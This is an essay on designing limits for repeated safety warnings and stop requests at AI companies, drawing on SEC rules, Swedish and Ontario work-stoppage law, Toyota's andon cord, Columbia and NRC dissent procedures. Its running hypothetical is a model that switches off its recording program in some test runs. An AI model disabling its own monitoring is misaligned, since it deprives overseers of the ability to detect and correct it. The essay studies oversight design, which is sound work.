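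Some companies wanted much stricter limits. ExxonMobil suggested thresholds of 10%, 25% and 50%, so a proposal could return after three votes only if it had won at least half the latest one. The SEC had proposed a "momentum" rule that would have let a company exclude a proposal after three votes if it fell short of a majority in the latest vote and its support had dropped by a tenth or more since the previous one. Critics noted that the rule might shut out a proposal that slipped to 44% while one that stayed at 27% could return. The SEC dropped the idea. The general counsel of the Council of Institutional Investors called it "a complicated and ill-designed attempt to block certain proposals", according to IR Magazine's *SEC finalizes Rule 14a-8 reforms* (2020).

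The thresholds are hardest to meet where insiders control the votes. In some companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, founders hold shares with extra voting power. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal that holders of 60% of the remaining votes support, it gets 24% overall, and the company could exclude it after a third vote. Investors asked the SEC to count votes differently at such companies, but it declined. If most reviewers at an AI company worked on the release, a rule that let staff raise a matter again only if enough reviewers had backed it would have the same flaw.

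The SEC also rejected an exception for changed circumstances, which two commenters had suggested, because it thought judging how new developments would affect the vote would often be difficult. If a proposal about flood risk gets 4% in 2026 and a flood then closes the company's main factory, the company can still refuse the same proposal in 2027. This is a nuisance for shareholders, but a similar rule would be worse for the evaluator with the strange logs, because it would block her even when she had a new test result, the best reason to ask again. A three-year cooling-off period would also outlast most AI models. The EU whistleblower directive handles new evidence better, because an authority can't close a repetitive report that contains meaningful new information.

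### Getting around the limit

The SEC expected some people to respond by submitting a rejected proposal to another company, or a proposal on a different topic to the same company. Companies can also waive the limit. Between 2011 and 2018, ten resubmitted proposals went to a vote even though companies could have excluded them.

A separate rule allows each person only one proposal per meeting. When the SEC introduced the rule in 1976, it foresaw that some people would try to evade it, for example by having others whose shares they controlled file in their own names. In 2020 the SEC extended the rule to representatives, so an adviser who files a proposal for one client cannot file a different one for another client at the same meeting. The rule treats a firm and all its employees as one person.

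The limit closes a loophole and does little harm to shareholders, who can still file for themselves with the adviser's help. It would be riskier at an AI company. If a safety team counted as one person, a researcher who found a flaw in the monitoring might have to keep quiet because a colleague had already filed about something else.

### When nobody referees the exclusions

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal usually asked SEC staff whether they would object. The staff's answer wasn't binding, but both sides generally accepted it. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving substantive answers to most of these requests, and on 14 August 2026 they stopped responding altogether, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Announces Decision to Stop Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026).

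A company can still exclude a proposal if it believes the rules allow it. A shareholder who disagrees may have to sue, and several have. In March 2026, New York State's comptroller sued BJ's Wholesale Club over a proposal on deforestation, and the campaign group As You Sow sued the insurer Chubb the next day over one on climate-related losses. JD Supra's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* attributes the rise in lawsuits to the SEC's retreat, since courts had rarely needed to interpret the rule before. Both disputes concerned the proposals' content, so they aren't evidence about the resubmission thresholds. But they show that when the recipient of a request decides whether it is valid, the sender may have to go to court to challenge that decision. New York State can afford to do so, but a junior researcher can't sue her employer every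 time it dismisses her second warning as a duplicate.

The limits may soon matter less, because the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), issued in September, would abolish the whole rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has raised concerns that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law, according to a spokesperson quoted by Ballotpedia. The investor group Ceres wants the SEC to withdraw the plan, arguing that shareholders would lose their main way of getting written requests onto the ballot. On 1 December, McRitchie was still giving opponents talking points for visits to Congress (*Lobby Day*, 2026).

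Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reported that support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026 while the number submitted kept falling. Supporters of a limit would predict this pattern, because people would stop filing weak proposals and the remaining ones would do better. The SEC had said in 2020 that higher thresholds might encourage proposals with wider appeal. But SEC staff had stopped reviewing most exclusions before the 2026 season, so companies may have left out more unpopular proposals. The figures can't separate the two explanations.

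### Two people and 14,000 tips

The SEC's whistleblower programme deals with much more repetition. It pays people 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million.

In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips, according to Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm. The SEC confirmed in its enforcement results that two people had sent more than 14,000 of them. That is 56% of the total, or about 28 tips each per working day. The same two sent about 12,000 more the following year, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). For 2023, the table uses approximate figures from Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*

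| Year to September | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | more than 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The flood of tips doesn't seem to have discouraged other people from sending their own. They sent roughly a third more tips in 2025 than in 2024, although the two people behind the flood were still sending thousands. The flood may well have slowed down the staff who sorted the tips, but the SEC's totals don't measure that.

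The SEC can permanently bar someone from the programme for making three award claims that it finds frivolous or without a plausible connection to the case. People make these claims much later than they send tips. After the SEC wins a case and posts a notice, anyone who believes her information led to the case can apply for a share of the money. Someone who sends 14,000 tips but never claims an award therefore cannot be barred under this rule.

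In 2025 the SEC barred five people from applying for awards and denied awards to 275, so most of those who failed could still try again. People can lose a claim without acting in bad faith, for example because investigators never used what they sent. SEC staff can also warn a claimant that her application looks frivolous, and if she withdraws it in time, it does not count towards the three that can lead to a bar. This sensibly protects people who have misunderstood the process.

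Refusing to pay for a person's tips is very different from refusing to read them. The SEC says it bars people because frivolous claims waste resources and delay people with good claims, which is an argument about money and paperwork. It describes the penalty as a bar from "participation in the Program", and its annual report does not explain whether staff still read a barred person's tips. A barred person can send an ordinary complaint, as any member of the public can, but she has less reason to, so she might keep quiet if she later comes across a real fraud. The bar could suppress some real warnings in this way, though probably not many, since it affects five people a year.

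The SEC also cuts awards for people who report too late. It did so eight times in 2025, reasoning that early reports help it protect investors and collect evidence. A yearly cap on stop requests would instead encourage the evaluator to save them for later. The SEC's approach seems better suited to AI safety, where waiting can let a launch go ahead.

The SEC handles weak claims mostly by rejecting them quickly. In 2025 it issued 198 preliminary summary dispositions, which use a shortened process to deny claims that do not need a full review. Similarly, if a duplicate report at an AI company contained nothing new, a reviewer could close it in ten minutes with a note explaining why.

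### Do more internal reports mean more trouble?

Many companies run hotlines for staff to report misconduct. Executives may assume that many reports mean widespread misconduct, and be tempted to reduce the number of reports.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found signs of the opposite. They obtained records of more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, the largest seller of these systems, covering employees of American public companies. They compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the company's later lawsuits and settlements, allowing for differences between companies such as size.

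Companies with more reports tended to have fewer legal problems. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between average and fairly heavy use, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. This may be because managers fixed problems before the people affected went to court or to a regulator.

Good management could also explain both findings. Staff who trust their bosses may use the hotline more, and a company with trustworthy bosses may attract fewer lawsuits, even if no report changes anything. In a badly run company, managers might scare staff away from the hotline and also break the law. Stubben and Welch could adjust for company size, but trust is much harder to measure. All the companies chose to buy a NAVEX system, so they may differ from companies that didn't.

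A large company could distinguish between these explanations by limiting reports in some randomly chosen offices first and comparing what happened there with the rest. Without such an experiment, the study is a good reason to doubt that a high volume of reports is a bad sign, but it can't be used to estimate how many lawsuits a limit would cause.

Stubben and Welch also measure the total number of reports, without separating repeats from first reports. Ten employees who report once each and one employee who reports ten times produce the same count. A limit that removed only exact duplicates might therefore do no harm, and the relationship they found between total reports and lawsuits could still hold.

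### Are repeat reporters less reliable?

A manager who wants to limit repeat reports probably believes that the same few people keep complaining about nothing. A company could test this by comparing how often its investigators confirm at least part of what first-time and repeat reporters allege.

The published comparisons appear to come only from hotline vendors, chiefly NAVEX in its yearly benchmark reports for customers. In those reports, the two groups have tended to have fairly similar results, and NAVEX advises companies not to dismiss repeat reporters. NAVEX sells the systems that receive and track the reports, so it has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. The finding could still be true, and NAVEX has more data than anyone else, but independent researchers should check it before anybody relies on it.

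Even accurate rates would need careful interpretation, because the company decides which reports it substantiates. If investigators consider someone a troublemaker, they may look less hard at her fourth report and confirm less of it, which makes her seem even less reliable. Anonymous reporters are also difficult to classify, since a company may not know that two messages came from the same person. And a repeat reporter may be raising a new issue, such as a safety fault in June after a theft in March.

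A modest gap in reliability between first-time and repeat reporters would not justify a limit. Suppose a company confirms 40 in every 100 first-time reports and 30 in every 100 repeat ones. If it refused to read repeat reports, it would miss 30 real problems for every 70 mistaken reports it avoided. That would be worthwhile only if reading a report took a great deal of work. Reports to company hotlines are mostly about matters such as harassment or theft, which an investigator can check by interviewing witnesses and reading records. An AI company may need days of testing to find out whether an evaluator is right, so each repeat report could take more work.

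### A vote, a payment or a hearing

The resubmission thresholds restrict access to a vote. A shareholder whose proposal got 4% can still write to the board, talk to other investors and speak to the press. The SEC's bar restricts access to a payment, and a barred person can still report a fraud. Both limits apply to the part that burdens others most, and the information can still reach someone who might use it.

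A cap on hotline reports would mean that some reports go unread. If the company refused to open the evaluator's second report, it couldn't tell whether she had repeated herself or found the same behaviour in forty more runs. An auditor who finds a crime must report it to the board and then to the SEC if managers don't act, but an employee whose company won't read her report may have no other way to raise the problem internally.

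A stop request can lead to a hold on work, much as a proposal can lead to a vote and a tip to a payment. A company could limit how often requests halt work automatically and still read every request. Some of the reading would be tedious and repetitive, but if the SEC can take in 12,000 tips a year from two people, an AI company can probably handle a few repeat messages about the same launch.

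## What do stop rights in other workplaces show?

Swedish safety representatives, Toyota assembly workers and hospital nurses can interrupt work or call for help on their own judgement, with no yearly limit. Their employers keep the interruptions tolerable mainly by dealing with each one quickly. These cases also suggest that a company introducing such a right should worry at least as much about staff who stay quiet, or who ask and get no answer, as about staff who ask too often.

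### Sweden's safety representatives

A Swedish workplace with at least five employees is supposed to have a safety representative, a member of staff whom the local union normally appoints. Under the Work Environment Act, she can halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health. *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a guide from the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), describes the procedure. She tells the employer that she has stopped the work and why. If the employer agrees about the danger, work resumes once the problem is fixed and she thinks it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same or next day and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately, and both sides have three weeks to appeal to a court.

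An employer that does nothing cannot restart the work. At an AI company without a hold, doing nothing lets the launch go ahead.

The Act allows the representative to stop work only if she cannot get the danger removed by raising it with the employer. Pappers (2024), the Swedish paper workers' union, gives its representatives a form to record whether they spoke to the supervisors before the stop, what the supervisors thought and how to remove the danger. It also states that the stop applies even if the employer does the job himself, so a manager can't get round it by taking over the machine.

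A safety representative who stops work does not have to pay for losses that the stop causes, according to Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working life. Her colleagues have less protection, since the Act doesn't guarantee their wages while they are idle. The Labour Court has ruled that they keep their pay if she had reason to stop the work, meaning that she considered the problem carefully and acted responsibly enough to justify the decision. The court added that this test must not be so strict that representatives are afraid to use their rights. The test resembles the idea of a legitimate alarm, because a representative can be wrong about the danger and still pass.

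Arbetsmiljöverket publishes yearly figures for stops that employers disputed. The table's last column covers a milder procedure, in which a representative unhappy with the employer's response asks the authority to step in while work continues.

| Year | Disputed stops | Inspections after disputed stops | Requests without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 |
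| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 |

Employers disputed about 97 stops a year on average. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024) cites union figures of about 96,000 safety representatives, so there was roughly one disputed stop a year for every thousand representatives. Representatives also made requests without stopping work at least four times as often. Many of those requests probably concerned problems that weren't urgent, but the figures fit the idea that people will often raise a problem without halting work if they can get a hearing that way.

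The counts leave out every stop that an employer accepted, because nobody has to report those. They also don't show how many disputed stops the authority upheld. Even that share would be hard to interpret, because employers presumably accept the most obvious dangers, and the authority resolves many of the remaining cases by getting the two sides to agree on a solution, without a ruling. For the same reason, an AI company that judged its safety staff only by the disputes they won would make their record look worse than it was.

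The low number of disputes is fairly good evidence that an unlimited right to halt work doesn't have to lead to constant halts. Sweden has kept the right through more than 1,000 disputes, according to Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp* (2026). But some representatives may also be afraid to use it. When the authority commissioned discussions with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations, participants from the blue-collar unions said that insecure jobs and fear of falling out with managers and colleagues put people off becoming representatives, and that the role can seem troublesome. Somebody who worries about falling out with colleagues before taking the role will probably still worry when she has to stop a colleague's work.

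Sweden's procedure would need changes before it could help the evaluator who found a model switching off its recording program. It protects people at work, so she could not use it to protect the public from a release. In 2025 the most common reasons for disputed stops were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment. An inspector who visits a school or a care home can often judge such hazards in a day. No government inspector could yet judge as quickly and confidently whether three bad runs in two hundred make a model dangerous.

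### Ontario asks for a second opinion

In the Canadian province of Ontario, stopping work normally takes two people, one from management and one from the workforce. Larger workplaces have a joint health and safety committee, on which at least one manager and one worker have extra training as "certified members". Under the Occupational Health and Safety Act, a certified member who suspects a danger first asks a supervisor to investigate in her presence. If she is still worried, she calls in a certified member from the other side. If the two agree, they can direct the employer to stop the work. If they disagree, either can ask a government inspector to decide.

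They can do this only in what the Act calls dangerous circumstances. Someone must be breaking the Act or its regulations, the breach must put a worker at risk, and any delay in controlling the risk must be likely to do serious harm. Ontario's test is therefore stricter than Sweden's, where the danger alone is enough. The evaluator would not meet the first condition unless she could name a rule that the company had broken.

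One certified member can stop work alone only if the employer has agreed to this in advance or the Ontario Labour Relations Board has decided that the joint procedure would not protect workers at that site. So an employer with a poor record can lose the benefit of a second opinion before work stops.

In Ontario, an employer can complain to the board, within 30 days, that a certified member used the power recklessly or in bad faith, and the board can take away her certification. A worker or a union can make the same kind of complaint about a member who recklessly or in bad faith failed to use it. Allowing both complaints is sensible, because a certified manager who refuses to look at an obvious hazard does at least as much harm as a worker who invents one. It also matters that the board hears the complaint rather than the employer, who is one of the parties.

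The second certified member's signature is more useful here than the thirty signatures on a petition in Northern Ireland, because each certified member has to look at the hazard, while a legislator can sign out of party loyalty. An AI company could copy the idea by having a second researcher read the logs. But if that researcher reports to the head of the release, she may find reasons to disagree, and the company would need someone like Ontario's inspector to decide.

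### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

A Toyota worker who sees a loose part or falls behind can pull a cord that runs along the assembly line, called the *andon* cord. Pulling it lights up a board that shows where the problem is. The line keeps moving while a team leader walks over. If the two of them fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the leader cancels the alarm. If they need longer, that section of the line stops. Plants usually keep a few cars between sections, so a short stop in one section doesn't immediately halt the rest.

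Pulling the cord therefore calls for help, and production stops if nobody resolves the problem in time. A worker who notices something wrong can pull it without deciding whether the fault is worth stopping the factory for, because someone more experienced arrives within about a minute to make that decision.

BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. These are a journalist's figures for two plants with different products and histories, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is too large to suggest that Ford's trucks just had fewer faults. If the mistrust explanation is right, a Ford manager would have been wrong to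 take two pulls a week as a sign that all was well.

A short, cheap stop invites many requests because workers need very little evidence to justify one. A minute of a team leader's time costs far less than taking a finished car apart, so pulling the cord is worthwhile even when the chance of a real defect is very low. The system can save money even if most pulls turn up nothing important. Frequent use also makes pulling the cord safer for the worker, because one pull draws little attention in a plant that has hundreds a day. An evaluator who has halted one launch in three years will be known for it.

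Pulling the cord also trains workers. A worker learns within minutes whether she noticed a real fault, and after fifty pulls she should be better at recognizing one. An AI evaluator who asks for two holds a year gets hardly any of this practice, and if the company refuses both, she may never find out whether she was right.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts from its monitoring software works similarly, since an alert leads to a pause only if staff can't rule it out in time. Extending the rule to reports from employees would make it much more like Toyota's cord. The extended rule would suit an agent test or a single experiment better than a very large training run, where even a short interruption might waste a lot of expensive computing time.

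### Three requests for pictures of *Columbia*

About 81 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. According to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, which reproduces the accident investigation board's account, NASA staff made three separate requests for images, and there were at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage.

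Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch pictures, made the first request on 17 January. He asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who had a high security clearance and knew how to ask for military images. Hale agreed to pursue it and, according to a NASA case study (2013), followed up on the fifth day of the flight.

The second request came on 21 January, when Bob White phoned Lambert Austin, a senior engineer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. White was a manager at United Space Alliance, a contractor whose staff were helping to assess the damage. Austin then asked the Defense Department what getting such images would involve, but told its representative that he was only gathering information.

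Rodney Rocha made the third request the same day. He helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who had to work out how badly the foam had damaged the shuttle. He emailed his manager, Paul Shack, to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

All three had failed by the end of 22 January. The Defense Department had begun looking for suitable equipment when Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the approaches he and Hale had made. Ham tried to find out who needed the images but did not reach the Debris Assessment Team. She concluded that nobody had a formal requirement for them and had the work cancelled. A NASA liaison officer then told the military that the strike was not a major problem and that NASA needed to make sure future requests came through official channels. Shack told Rocha that managers would not ask for pictures.

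Rocha wrote a reply that called this decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and that having already raised the matter with Shack he would defer to management. He had no written limit on how often he could ask, but he stopped after one request was refused.

Shuttle managers decided early that the foam strike posed no safety issue, and were telling colleagues so by the afternoon of 17 January, before any analysis had started. At a meeting four days later, Ham played down the strike's importance for the mission, saying "there is not much we can do about it". Yet in an email that day she called NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after a similar loss of foam "lousy". Her team was supposed to meet daily during missions but met only five times on this one, which gave engineers fewer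 chances to change anyone's mind.

The engineers also had weak evidence, for a reason AI evaluators will recognize. They estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model designed for debris of about three cubic inches. The foam was some 400 times larger than the pieces used to test the model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model had exaggerated damage in earlier tests. They needed pictures to find out where the foam had struck, but managers wanted to see a definite need before requesting any, and pictures were the best way to establish that need. The board pointed out that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe.

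Late in the flight, NASA had one more chance to get pictures of *Columbia*. In a letter described by Spaceflight Now, William Readdy, a senior NASA official, recalled that a colleague visited him to pass on another agency's offer to observe the shuttle in orbit. NASA would have had to request this as an emergency or a high priority. Readdy explained that analysts had already looked at the debris and reported on it. He later told the board that he had accepted the offer on the condition that it did not interfere with other work, and NASA received no pictures.

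*Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That spring, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, according to Furniss in the aviation magazine *Flight International*. The board's final report, however, concluded that sending the shuttle *Atlantis* to rescue the crew would have been very difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

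A repeat limit would have made this worse. If NASA had allowed only one request per problem, Page's would have been the one, and White and Rocha could not have made theirs even though Page's was getting no result. The engineers had no common record. Three groups wanted the same pictures, but each asked a different manager, so Ham could look for a requirement without finding the people who had it. If all three requests had been in one log, she would at least have known whom to call.

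Having a safety department didn't solve the problem either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the shuttle's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools for a proper assessment. According to Spaceflight Now, the board judged management practices to be as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

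*Columbia* is famous because the engineers' worry turned out to be justified. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, so NASA's managers had some reason to expect another harmless strike. The case shows in unusual detail how an organisation can lose a warning that several people gave, but not how many of NASA's other requests for extra checks would have wasted time.

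### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gives its staff two ways to put a disagreement on record. The first is non-concurrence. An employee who is asked to approve a document, such as an inspection report, can refuse and write down why. Her managers can still issue the document, but they have to respond in writing, and her objection stays with it.

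The second is a differing professional opinion, which an employee can file against a position the agency has already adopted. A small panel studies it. The panel's members weren't involved in the original decision, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. An employee who loses can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. Columbia's engineers had nothing like this, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an equivalent for safety disagreements.

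The NRC also limits repeats by refusing to take up an opinion on an issue it has already considered through this procedure, unless the employee has significant new information. This limit resembles the EU whistleblower directive's rule for repetitive reports, and it avoids the main fault in the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, which has no exception for new facts. The employee must still recognise new information and get it accepted as significant, and managers have an obvious temptation to decide that it isn't.

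Michael Peck used both procedures. He had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, and he thought new research on nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. In 2012 he refused to concur with an inspection report on the issue. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the reactors should not run until the owner had shown they could withstand the shaking. The plant kept running throughout the dispute. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014.

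Unlike Rocha, Peck got a full written answer from people who had studied his argument, but he waited about 14 months for it. That may be acceptable for a disagreement about earthquakes that might not happen for centuries, although one could have struck while he waited. An AI company could release several models in that time, so an evaluator who used a procedure like this would usually get an answer only after customers already had the system.

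The agency, which then had more than 3,500 employees, numbers these opinions by year, and Peck's, filed in July 2013, was only the second that year. So few filings leave little room for obstruction, and even a lazy or malicious employee could waste only one panel's time. The low number may also mean that staff can usually settle disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. The NRC took the second possibility seriously enough to publish a study in 2018 of reprisals and their chilling effect on its staff. Some employees who had used the procedures said they had suffered retaliation, which agency policy forbids. Their accounts are hard to check because a manager can always find another reason for a poor appraisal, but even unproven accounts may deter cautious colleagues from filing.

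### Hospital teams that any nurse can call

Hospitals have run the best experiment on whether a right to raise the alarm improves results. Patients often get visibly worse for hours before their hearts stop, and a ward nurse may see this before a doctor does. Many hospitals therefore have a medical emergency team, usually with staff from intensive care, that any nurse can call directly. Nurses can call if, for example, a patient's pulse or blood pressure passes a set limit, or simply because they are seriously worried. Allowing calls based on worry alone sets a very low standard of evidence, which lets nurses act on a suspicion they can't yet explain.

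The MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, included 23 Australian hospitals. The researchers randomly chose 12 to introduce such a team, while the other 11 carried on as before. The 12 hospitals spent four months training staff and setting up their teams. Over the next six months, the researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care in all 23 hospitals.

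Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But patients did not do clearly better. The hospitals with teams had 5.31 serious events per 1,000 admissions and the others had 5.86, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The calls may still have helped. Results improved in both groups during the trial, perhaps because hospitals without the new teams were also paying more attention to sick patients. The number of serious events varied a lot between hospitals, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. And in the hospitals with teams, staff called for only about 30% of the patients who met the criteria well before an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

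A later analysis of the same trial, by Jack Chen and colleagues in 2009, looked at how early staff made the calls. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of calls made before a cardiac arrest or death, there were about two fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and one fewer unexpected death per 10,000 admissions. This suggests that early calls save lives, but it is weaker evidence than the main trial because nobody randomly assigned hospitals to call early. Staff at a well-run hospital might call sooner and look after patients better in other ways.

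In 2006, Daryl Jones and colleagues asked 351 nurses at a Melbourne hospital why they didn't call the team more often. Only 2% said they held back because they feared criticism of their care, and 10% because they feared someone would think the patient wasn't sick enough. But 72% said they would call the ward's own doctor first, although the hospital's rules required them to call the team. The nurses may have understated their fears to an interviewer, but their answers suggest that habit and respect for the usual hierarchy kept more of them from calling than fear did. Rocha similarly deferred to the managers above him.

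An AI company could make the same mistake by announcing a right to request stops and assuming that staff will use it. Staff in the MERIT hospitals made too few calls, even after four months of preparation and with no cap on calls. A cap would have given nurses another reason to wait until they were sure, but early calls seem to do the most good.

### Length, speed and protection

These procedures differ in how long work stops, how fast someone rules on the matter and what protects the person who spoke up.

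| Procedure | How long work stops | Who decides, and how fast | Protection for the person asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish stop | Until the danger is gone or the authority rules | The authority, normally after an inspection the same or the next day | Not liable for losses |
| Ontario joint stop | Until the two members or an inspector cancel it | Both certified members, or an inspector if they disagree | Ban on reprisals; can lose certification for reckless or bad-faith use |
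| Toyota's cord | Usually not at all, or for minutes | A team leader, within about a minute | Pulling it is part of the job |
| *Columbia* image requests | No stop | Managers, with no deadline and no written answer | None that Rocha relied on |
| NRC differing opinion | No stop | A panel and a senior manager; 14 months with the appeal in Peck's case | Policy against retaliation |
| Hospital emergency call | No stop; extra help arrives | The emergency team, within minutes | Hospital rules let any nurse call |

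Settling stop requests quickly seems to achieve much of what a repeat limit is supposed to achieve. A Swedish representative who wanted to obstruct her employer could usually do so for only a day or two before an inspector sent everyone back to work. If a hold costs an AI company $5 million a day, a false alarm settled in one day costs $5 million, while one settled in three days costs $15 million. The company can therefore afford to hear more requests if it settles them quickly. The NRC takes months to reach a decision, so halting work in the meantime would be far more expensive, which helps explain why the NRC doesn't do it.

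Protection matters too, but it doesn't replace a quick answer. A formal policy protects dissenters at the NRC, yet some still feared for their careers. Toyota's workers need less protection because pulling the cord is routine and the matter is over in minutes, which leaves little to punish. The Swedish representative falls between the two. The law shields her from claims for damages and the inspector makes the final decision, but she still has to face the colleagues whose work she interrupted.

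The Swedish and Ontario procedures also send a dispute to someone the employer doesn't pay. At NASA, the people who turned down the request for pictures were responsible for keeping the flight on schedule. If an AI company asked the head of the release to decide on a stop request, it could get a ruling within a day, but the evaluator would gain very little.

A quick ruling on the evaluator's logs may be realistic. If the model switches off its recording program in 1.5% of runs, repeating the test 200 times would give about a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once more. A company with enough computers could do those runs side by side, perhaps overnight if each one is short enough. Deciding whether the fault lies in the model or in the test could take longer, but by Wednesday morning the company would at least have four hundred runs to judge from instead of two hundred, and a day left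 to decide about Thursday's launch.

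## Which rules can deter obstruction without silencing warnings?

The safest rules limit how often or how long a request can halt work, but still require someone to read every request. Having a request read does little to help someone obstruct a launch. It may still be enough when the warning is real, provided that the reader understands the evidence and has time to act before the harm occurs.

### Six rules and how people get round them

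| Rule | Error it reduces | Error it increases | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on requests per person | Needless halts | Missed dangers, especially in a bad year | Staff file through colleagues; managers wait until a critic has used up her requests |
| New evidence for any repeat | Needless halts from repetition | Missed dangers, if the first ruling misjudged the same facts | Staff save a result for next time; managers restrict access or call every result insignificant |
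| Co-signature by a colleague | Needless halts from one person's mistake or malice | Missed dangers that only one person has noticed | Friends sign without reading; managers put pressure on possible signers |
| Different decision-maker for a repeat | Missed dangers | Needless halts | Staff keep asking until somebody agrees; managers pick a compliant second judge |
| Hold that expires unless extended | Long needless halts | Missed dangers that take longer to confirm than the hold lasts | Staff file again as each hold ends; managers let the time run out |
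| Penalty for proven bad faith | Needless halts from obstruction | Missed dangers, if honest staff fear an accusation | Obstructers claim to be sincere; managers threaten to accuse critics |

A cap is the easiest of these rules to apply because it applies regardless of a request's merit, which is also its main fault. The other rules require someone to make a judgment, such as whether evidence is new, so much depends on who makes it.

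The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, already requires employees to present new evidence if they want to repeat a dissent. Under its handbook (NRC, 2023), the official who runs the dissent programme decides whether to accept a submission, so the manager whose decision is in dispute can't reject it as a repeat. The bar on repeats is harsh in one respect, because it also covers issues that the programme earlier declined to accept. An employee whose first submission was screened out may not get another chance.

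A co-signature helps most when the colleague has studied the evidence himself. But it also requires two people to risk annoying their managers, and after managers dismiss a few requests, a worried researcher may not find anyone willing to sign.

Sending a repeat request to a different decision-maker is the only one of the six rules aimed mainly at missed dangers. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 40% of sound requests and wrongly grants 20% of unsound ones. If a second reviewer considers every request the first refused, the company refuses only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of sound requests, but it grants 1 − 0.8² = 36% of unsound ones. With a third reviewer, the figures would be 6% and 49%. One extra review looks worthwhile when a missed danger is much worse than a delay, but with no limit on reviews, almost any request would eventually succeed. These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently.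 If both report to the executive who wants the launch, the second will probably give the same answer as the first.

American environmental law has something like an expiring hold. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the federal regulator can order a polluter to stop without first going to court if a lawsuit isn't practicable, but the order lasts no more than sixty days. This lets the regulator act quickly without being able to keep a business closed indefinitely on its own authority. At an AI company, an expiring hold would last hours or days. To stop managers from letting the time run out, the company could automatically extend the hold once if the decision-maker hasn't answered in writing.

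### What alarm handles and stop buttons show about penalties

Railways have long used penalties to deter misuse of emergency alarms. In 1933 a train's alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and London's railway byelaws still make it an offence to use an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Perez cites the English operator Greater Anglia, which still recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the fine, but the railway has evidently decided to keep the handles and tolerate the remaining misuse.

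Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

People may not press a stop button even when it is marked. In February 2026 a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past without pressing the button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked, especially since the earlier death had been in the news, but the two incidents fit the experience of hospitals, where staff called for help too seldom even though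 they had an unlimited right to do so.

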